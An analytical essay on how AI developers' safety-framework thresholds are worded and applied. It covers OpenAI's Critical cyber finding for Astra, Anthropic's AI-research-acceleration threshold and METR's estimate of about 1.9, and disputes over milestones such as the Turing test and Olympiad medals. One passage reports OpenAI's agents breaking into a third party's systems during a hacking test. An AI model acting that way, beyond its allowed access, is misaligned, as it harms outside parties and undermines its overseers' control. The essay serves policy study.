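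OpenAI applied both kinds of rule to the same model in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security, extended its monitoring of the model, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

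The first evidence for the second announcement was Astra's score of 100 percent on a test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and, starting from an ordinary user's account, gained full control of a hardened operating system.

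These results are strong evidence that Astra can attack well-protected software without a person guiding each step. But the threshold requires exploits in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples come from only a few, so the company's experts had to judge how far those examples would generalize. OpenAI had begun its precautions more than three weeks earlier, so this judgement made less practical difference than it would have under a rule that required proof.

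### Buffers and alert thresholds

A company can also leave a buffer by acting below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose it considers a model dangerous if 25 percent of novices succeed with it, and expects that better prompts and tools could raise a model's score by as much as eight percentage points before the next round of tests. It might then prepare safeguards once a model reaches 17 percent.

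The buffer moves the borderline from 25 percent to 17, and the company can still be unsure whether a model measured at 16 has reached it. A mistake there is less serious, as with the rule for sending borderline models to a review panel. But the buffer is only as reliable as the eight-point estimate. If the rule only requires models to be "sufficiently far" below the threshold, its wording doesn't settle whether eight points is far enough.

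Anthropic's earlier testing method used an exact buffer of this kind, a sixfold margin between current models and a capability threshold. In 2024 the company replaced that figure with "informal estimates" of future progress, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise one. It kept more exact rules for when to test again, and its 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model.

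Fast progress makes it hard to choose the size of a buffer. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a practice hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. That gain would have exceeded a 20-point buffer. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as having reached it.

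Google DeepMind uses early triggers, called "alert thresholds", to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely. If it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, its response may include updating the threshold. This is reasonable if the first estimate was too cautious, but it also lets the company change a threshold after a model has reached it, so outsiders would need to see both the old threshold and the reason for the change.

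### From named tests to a "strong argument"

Anthropic originally planned to name its tests in advance and have its board approve them. In October 2024 it began requiring an "affirmative case" that each model was far enough below the thresholds. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic made the change mainly because tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its most accurate tests changed so often that approving each one beforehand was impractical.

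The February 2026 rewrite went further by recommending that developers whose models reach a threshold make a "strong argument" for safety. For the lower weapons threshold, the argument must show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing it. "Significantly" appears both in the condition that triggers safeguards and in the standard those safeguards must meet. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

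OpenAI combines the two approaches. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but makes the final decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A high score can lead to expert testing or a wet-laboratory study. Google DeepMind likewise warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Knowing every test score would therefore not always let an outsider predict what either company would decide.

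*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by an Anthropic employee, predicts that the 2026 rewrite will upset people who value "hard commitments". It adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The earlier wording was therefore less binding than many readers thought. Still, a named test makes a revision easier to notice. If a company promises to act at a score of 50 percent and later changes this to 70, anyone can see the change. It is much harder to tell whether a company has become easier to persuade by a "strong argument".

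Loose commitments appear to be common. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that also examined Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, with a median of 18. The study criticizes vague commitments and finds that companies generally don't set numerical limits on acceptable risk or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Its scores measure how well the frameworks match established practice. They don't show how safely the companies behave, since a company could follow a vague policy carefully or ignore an exact one.

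### Rules, standards and who applies them

Lawyers would call Anthropic's change a move from a rule to a standard. A speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write but less to apply, so they are the better choice when similar cases come up often, as speeding does.

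There are few frontier models, and each differs from the last, so Kaplow's analysis partly supports Anthropic's choice. A detailed test isn't worth writing if it will be out of date after two or three models. The case for rules would be stronger if a regulator had to assess hundreds of models a year, or if companies needed to know well in advance which models would require expensive safeguards.

*The Concept of Law* (Hart, 1961) gives another reason for flexibility. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but its drafter may never have thought about roller skates or an electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general rules "open texture". Drafters can't foresee every combination of facts, and they often haven't decided exactly what they want in the cases they didn't foresee.

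In 2023, Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not need those safeguards, and made it a checkpoint that would prompt further testing. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. A more exact description of self-copying would have made the original threshold easier to apply, but would not have corrected the level at which it was set.

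Endicott (2011) argues in *The Value of Vagueness* that precision can make a law more arbitrary. English law, for example, makes it an offence to abandon a child in a manner likely to cause unnecessary suffering. A rule that specified the child's age and the number of minutes would punish some harmless absences and permit some dangerous ones. Waldron (2011) adds in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* that a vague standard can guide people by making them think. Someone told to drive at a reasonable speed has to pay attention to the weather, the traffic and the road. Similarly, a company that has to argue for a model's safety must consider how people might misuse it. If it only had to keep a score below 50 percent, it could concentrate on the score.

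These arguments apply only partly to AI companies. A driver has to judge what speed is reasonable, but a police officer and a court may disagree. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company must obtain an outside review only if the trust that elects part of its board requests one, or if its report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The GovAI post criticizes Google DeepMind for not specifying who can block a release. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what makes a good argument, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

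Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and OpenAI publicly placed Astra above its highest cyber threshold. Both decisions cost money and made the products less convenient for some customers. They are some evidence against critics' worry that a company judging its own vague line can always find itself below it. They show that a company can decide against its short-term interest, but not how it would decide if the result were an indefinite pause.

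OpenAI's framework nearly had this effect. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the company could not rule out the capability, some training and testing of Astra continued under the new requirements, while a significant number of other projects remained paused. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks because of a separate incident, in which its AI agents broke into a third party's systems during a hacking test. It restarted a large training run on 28 August.

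Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from releasing it. The company had assumed the worst when in doubt about Astra's abilities, but it did not apply the same caution to its doubt about the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of whether users could get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. The framework does not specify what refusal rate would be sufficient.

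## A threshold set at a factor of two: Anthropic's research-acceleration line in 2026

Most thresholds in the scaling policies depend on words like "significantly", but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains a number. One way to meet it is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The company worries that such AI could lead to all the other dangerous capabilities very quickly. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, METR and outside researchers were using speedup estimates close to 2 and disagreed about whether the company had met the threshold.

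### Two readings of "two years into one"

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times. In March 2025, it separated the ability to automate entry-level AI research from the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". In February 2026, it quantified the acceleration as two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in a single year. In April, it specified in version 3.1 that this meant progress in capabilities rather than researchers' productivity.

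The two readings are far apart, for reasons that Cotra sets out. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more computing power, and faster researchers speed up only the algorithms. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double the rate at which they improve algorithms. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed. If algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the model gives these figures:

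| Researchers' speed | Rate of algorithmic progress | Rate of capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

A company could therefore double its researchers' productivity while its models improved only a fifth faster. Cotra thinks doubling the pace of capability progress today may take about a tenfold speed-up, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

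Nobody has a good measure of researchers' speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers even a fourfold gain very unlikely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold on average, but this figure came from emoji votes in informal Slack polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Because Anthropic based its threshold on capabilities, it did not have to settle how much faster its researchers were working, but it did have to measure the rate of progress.

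### The test in version 3.4

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, offers two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities.
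- The rate must be double both the rate the company would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to AI research.
- An extended rate is one that lasted for at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automating research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

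The word "expect" allows the company to act early. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. But the policy doesn't specify when the doubling must arrive or how probable it must be to count as expected. Someone who expected progress to double in 2035 would satisfy the literal wording today, which can hardly be what Anthropic meant.

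Because the rate must be double both baselines, the higher baseline sets the threshold. Suppose a company's models gained 12 points a year on some index during their best extended run without AI help, and the company thinks they would now gain 15 points a year without it. The threshold is then 30 points a year, although twice the historical rate is only 24. Researchers can calculate the historical rate from old scores once they decide when AI's contributions became "significant", but they can only estimate the expected rate, because it is how fast the models would improve if AI were not helping.

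Requiring three generations prevents one unusually good model from setting the historical baseline too high. The requirement does not apply to the doubled rate, so a single large jump might count as a doubling. The policy also doesn't define a generation, which matters because Anthropic releases models of several sizes under one version number.

The standard for AI's role is much looser than the factor of two. Automation has to plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, but Anthropic does not have to show that automation caused it.

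### Nine, eighteen and eighty-one

A footnote in the policy explains doubling with an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, and over two such years by 9 × 9 = 81. "Double the rate of progress" therefore means something like an 81-fold gain in effective compute in one year.

Someone who added the two nines instead of multiplying them would put the threshold at 18-fold. At the normal pace, an 18-fold gain takes about 16 months:

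ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.32 years

A company that reached the 18-fold line would be moving only about 1.3 times as fast as before. Anthropic's footnote multiplies the gains, which measures progress on a logarithmic scale where every ninefold gain is an equal step. This settles whether "double" means twice a ninefold gain or two ninefold gains in succession.

In this example, if computing power still grew threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold for the total to reach 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

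The footnote does not specify how to measure "aggregate capabilities" and mentions effective compute only as an illustration. The public estimates in November relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Equal steps on that index need not match equal steps in the logarithm of effective compute, so if the rate of progress doubles on one scale, it may not double on the other.

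### From "less than a factor of 2" to 1.97

The dispute began with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with its conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. METR criticized the small sample and framing of the report's survey on how staff used the model. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

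By August, acceleration had become the main question. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production software. The company said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster. According to Zinner, it based this on leading indicators that pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

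Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which it shared with METR. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

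At a factor of 1.97, one year brings as much progress as two years minus 11 days did before. "Less than two" was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed how close to two the figure was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

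### METR's estimate of 1.9

METR published that review on November 5 together with a broader study of Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

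| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They said a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

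Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic put the research-acceleration factor at 1.5 or more when it released Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 when it released a Haiku model. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, which someone could still argue from the public models alone.

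### The chance that the true factor is above 2

METR's interval can be turned into a rough probability that the main estimate's true value is above 2. The simplest method takes 1.9 as the middle value and assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, since the factor is a ratio. A 95 percent interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so:

- standard deviation = ln(2.8 / 1.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.159
- distance from 1.9 to 2 = ln(2 / 1.9) ≈ 0.051, or 0.32 standard deviations
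- probability of a value above 2 ≈ 37 percent

But METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, even on a logarithmic scale. Using the spread above 1.9 raises the probability to about 40 percent. Centring the curve on the middle of the interval, at about 2.05, raises it to 56 percent, though that ignores METR's main estimate.

A figure of around 40 percent is reasonable if the analysis behind the main estimate is right. It depends on reading a confidence interval as a statement of probability, which strictly requires an assumption about how likely each factor was before anyone saw the data. The interval also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out, and leaves out the choice of models and statistical method. METR's overall judgement of "about twice", with 1.3 and 3 both unsurprising, suggests roughly even odds.

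The policy doesn't specify what probability of exceeding 2 is enough. With the same relative uncertainty, a company that required a 5 percent chance would act once its central estimate reached 1.54, while one that required 95 percent would wait until 2.6. The choice of probability therefore moves the practical threshold by much more than the difference between 1.9 and 2.

### Crossed, not met, and met

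Anthropic's next statements appeared in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. According to Zinner, the company warned on October 26 that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amended filing on November 2, it added that this had already occurred and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On November 6, the day after METR's study appeared, Cotra concluded from the study and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Cotra argued that progress had been about twice as fast for a year, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast.

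In its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. A day later, Anthropic announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

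The two November documents are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the filing assessed the direction of the company's research. Cotra's conclusion is compatible with the filing's, but Cotra relied on progress that had already happened, while Anthropic relied on progress it expected.

Under the policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if "we determine" that the conditions hold. The company's determination can settle what the policy requires, but not whether progress has in fact doubled.

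### What people were disagreeing about

Some of the dispute comes from ambiguity that remained after the April revision. The policy covers both models and the pace of progress across models, so the question "Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?" can have different answers on consecutive days. The word "expect" could mean that the doubling is likely next month or later. Drafters could fix both problems by stating whether the test applies to a model or a company and adding a date and a probability.

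Measurement error accounts for the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. More benchmark results would narrow it, especially results from harder tests, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Brinsa reports that the wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Better data would therefore not narrow this range as easily. A capability index relies on such assumptions to measure the size of each gain, so the choice among them can determine whether progress counts as having doubled.

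The estimate also depends on the baseline. METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers (also reported in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

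*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, responds to METR's study by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up should not be explained by the same advance in reinforcement learning reaching it later.

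The policy's historical baseline is the fastest extended rate "we've observed", but it's unclear whether that means progress at Anthropic or anywhere in the industry. OpenAI's faster run began when AI agents were still of little help to researchers. If that run counts, and if it lasted for three generations, Anthropic's recent pace is only somewhat above the baseline and far less than double it.

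nostalgebraist's comparison also bears on attribution. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but says other factors probably had a large influence in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Brinsa adds that one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

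Even METR's central guesses leave the outcome unclear, because attribution affects the baseline too. Suppose progress is running at exactly twice its old rate and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed. Without AI, progress would then be running at 1.2 times the old rate, and AI would be multiplying that by:

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also derive a factor of 1.7 from METR's figures. Anthropic has met the test if "the rate we'd expect" without AI means the old trend, but is still below 2 if it means the rate today's staff and computing power would achieve without AI. Cotra's summary of the policy mentions only the old trend as a baseline, so this difficulty does not arise there.

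Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone chose the same baseline and had perfect data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, replots METR's graph and describes its recent trend as 29 points a year. At a factor of 1.9, that implies about 15 points a year before the acceleration, so an exact doubling would need about 30.5. Over a year, the difference between a factor of 1.9 and a factor of 2 is about 1.5 points, slightly less than the 1.6 or 1.7 points between two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same pretrained model.

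dprkay also finds that a large jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the data quite well. Whether a jump and a moderate acceleration add up to "double the rate" depends on the period over which one measures the rate, and the policy doesn't set a period. On Fine's theory of vagueness, if some acceptable ways of measuring put progress above the line and others put it below, "progress has doubled" is neither true nor false.

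People using the figures for other purposes didn't need to settle that question. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts because an AI-driven factor of 1.7 was about five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. For them, the difference between an estimate of 1.9 and one of 2.1 would mainly be a small change in the evidence, but under a policy with a cut-off at 2, it could decide whether safeguards apply.

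### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

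METR could name the kinds of evidence it had to withhold, which according to Bot Mutiny included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra says METR's reasons for thinking AI is causing most of the current acceleration are also missing. Readers therefore can't check the estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, though they can examine the index scores and try other trend lines, as dprkay did.

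Outsiders can check even less of the November 10 determination, because it rests on forecasts. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. A threshold based on expectations lets a company act before the danger arrives, but it also lets the company decide on evidence that nobody else can see. Anthropic decided against its own interest in this case, but if it had determined that it did not expect a doubling, outsiders would have had no better way to check.

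METR's independence offers some protection. Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work but did not pay it, and METR controlled its own conclusions. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It warned that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

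### What the determination changed

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training models. The company said in the filing that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Under the policy, Anthropic's plan for this threshold is to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside participants in its bug bounty programme do.

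The industry-wide recommendations are stricter. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states, or malicious employees with the highest level of access, could not use its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic's own commitments to meeting that standard depend on what its competitors do. It promises to delay development as needed to make such an argument if it has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It has also made commitments aimed at following the recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

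A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. The November determination was about expected progress, and the company had just said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, so it is unclear whether any existing model is "highly capable". The label also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

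## Disputes over whether past milestones were met

People argued about whether AI had reached various milestones long before Anthropic's doubling threshold. Some of those milestones are still disputed, while others, such as beating a Go champion, caused almost no dispute. Comparing how each milestone was worded, how it was tested and who judged it gives some evidence about which kinds of threshold people can agree have been met.

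### The Turing test in 2014 and 2025

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by seeing whether people who exchange typed messages with it can tell it from a human. He set no pass mark, but predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. The University of Reading turned that prediction into a pass mark for a contest in June 2014. *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (Physics Today, 2014) reports that 30 judges held five-minute keyboard conversations. A program would pass if they mistook it for a human more than 30 percent of the time.

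A chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 10 of the 30 judges, according to Slate (2014). The announcement, *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), called this the first time a program had passed the Turing test. Passing required fooling more than 30 percent of the judges, so the chatbot would have failed if it had fooled one fewer. With only 30 judges, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 19 to 51 percent.

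Critics mostly objected to the test rather than the count of judges fooled. Eugene Goostman posed as a boy writing in a foreign language, which gave it an excuse for odd answers and gaps in knowledge. In HuffPost's *Don't Believe The So-Called Turing Test Breakthrough*, Gary Marcus called the program "a tour de force of clever engineering" but a long way from genuine intelligence. It may not have been the first to clear the 30 percent bar. WordDisk's encyclopedia article *Eugene Goostman* lists a program that fooled five of ten judges in 1991 and another that won 59.3 percent of 1,334 votes in 2011. Nobody had the authority to rule on the claim, and researchers continued to treat the test as unpassed.

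Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much more careful version. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In each of 1,023 games, a questioner spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system at once, then chose which one was human. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the questioner that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and writes very short messages. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

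| System | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | By online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A system passed if its rate was not significantly below 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 passed with the persona, but without it both failed when the undergraduates asked the questions. GPT-4.5 without the persona scored 36 percent overall, which would have been enough to meet the 2014 pass mark. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on the pass mark, the prompt and the people asking the questions.

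This pass mark also depends on the number of games. Llama's 45 percent among undergraduates came from 108 games, too few to distinguish it from 50 percent. The same rate over ten times as many games would have been significantly below 50 percent, and Llama would have failed. This problem does not affect GPT-4.5 with the persona, because its rate was significantly above 50 percent in both groups.

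Later arguments will probably be about what passing the Turing test means. Jones and Bergen call Turing's paper "famously vague" about procedure, since it doesn't specify whether the questioners should be experts or what they should know about the people they talk to. A sceptic can always ask for longer conversations or better questioners. Most questioners in the experiment made small talk, and only about 12 percent tested knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems rather than directly measuring intelligence.

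### Medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has much more exact rules. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each and two sessions of four and a half hours, and the organisers set the medal cut-offs after marking. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, which met the silver-medal standard and was one point short of gold. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, marked the answers. Critics objected to the test conditions. People had translated the problems into a formal language for the systems, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

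In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested models on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, in ordinary English and within the students' time limits. Each model solved five problems and scored 35 points, exactly the cut-off for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking scheme, which was not public, and that a one-point deduction would reduce OpenAI's result from gold to silver. OpenAI had also announced its result before the date the organisers requested.

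OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could check them, and the doubt about marking faded. The conditions under which the model had produced the proofs were harder to check. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a team of students who had several days, or who made many attempts and submitted only the best, might win gold when they would otherwise have won nothing. The Olympiad's president confirmed that the organisers could judge whether the proofs were correct, but not how much computing power or human help had gone into them.

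The earlier "IMO Grand Challenge" used a stricter definition, which required the winning system to be open source and released before the contest began. Neither 2025 system met that condition, so the milestone was still unmet under that definition. In July 2026, AFP reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores. A perfect score is well above any medal cut-off, but the questions about marking and conditions still apply.

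### A forecasting question with four conditions

Forecasting sites have to decide such disputes because people earn points for correct predictions. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) tries to define a modest form of AGI by requiring one system to meet four conditions:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind needed for the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- It scores at least 90 percent on a set of common-sense language questions such as WinoGrande.
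- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem. The median forecast was 7 February 2027 when 1,645 people had made forecasts.

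Requiring all four conditions avoids the dispute over weights, since a high exam score cannot make up for failing at the game. The numbers are also exact, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about test conditions. Companies train models on huge amounts of web text, so a model could score far above the 75th percentile and still fail because it had seen too many SAT exams, which outsiders can't count. The Loebner contest ended without ever awarding its silver medal, so forecasters have no example of a sufficient pass and could reasonably disagree about whether a five-minute experiment like Jones and Bergen's is hard enough.

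The question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets the conditions, or a developer can confidently and credibly state that its system meets them. Otherwise, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decides by majority vote. The vote can settle the question even when the evidence is unclear, but forecasters then have to predict how a few people will interpret the wording, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The committee can decide who forecast correctly, but its decision would not oblige anyone else to call the system generally intelligent.

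### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals: an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Both goals use familiar jobs as a standard, but one intern might need hourly help while another might run a small project alone.

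On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. This definition removes much of the ambiguity, since it allows supervision and does not require the system to choose what to study. But it also makes the goal easier than some readers of the original phrase may have expected.

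As part of its evidence, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, and that agents across the research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the second figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also found that agents' success rates rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. It used another AI system to judge success and left out cases with uncertain outcomes.

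More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That is compatible with "under human direction", but the phrase doesn't specify how much direction an intern may need. OpenAI reported in November that its agents worked without help to complete an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Such a system "can" do these tasks in the sense that it sometimes succeeds, but a manager might say it can't yet do them reliably. The definition includes no required success rate.

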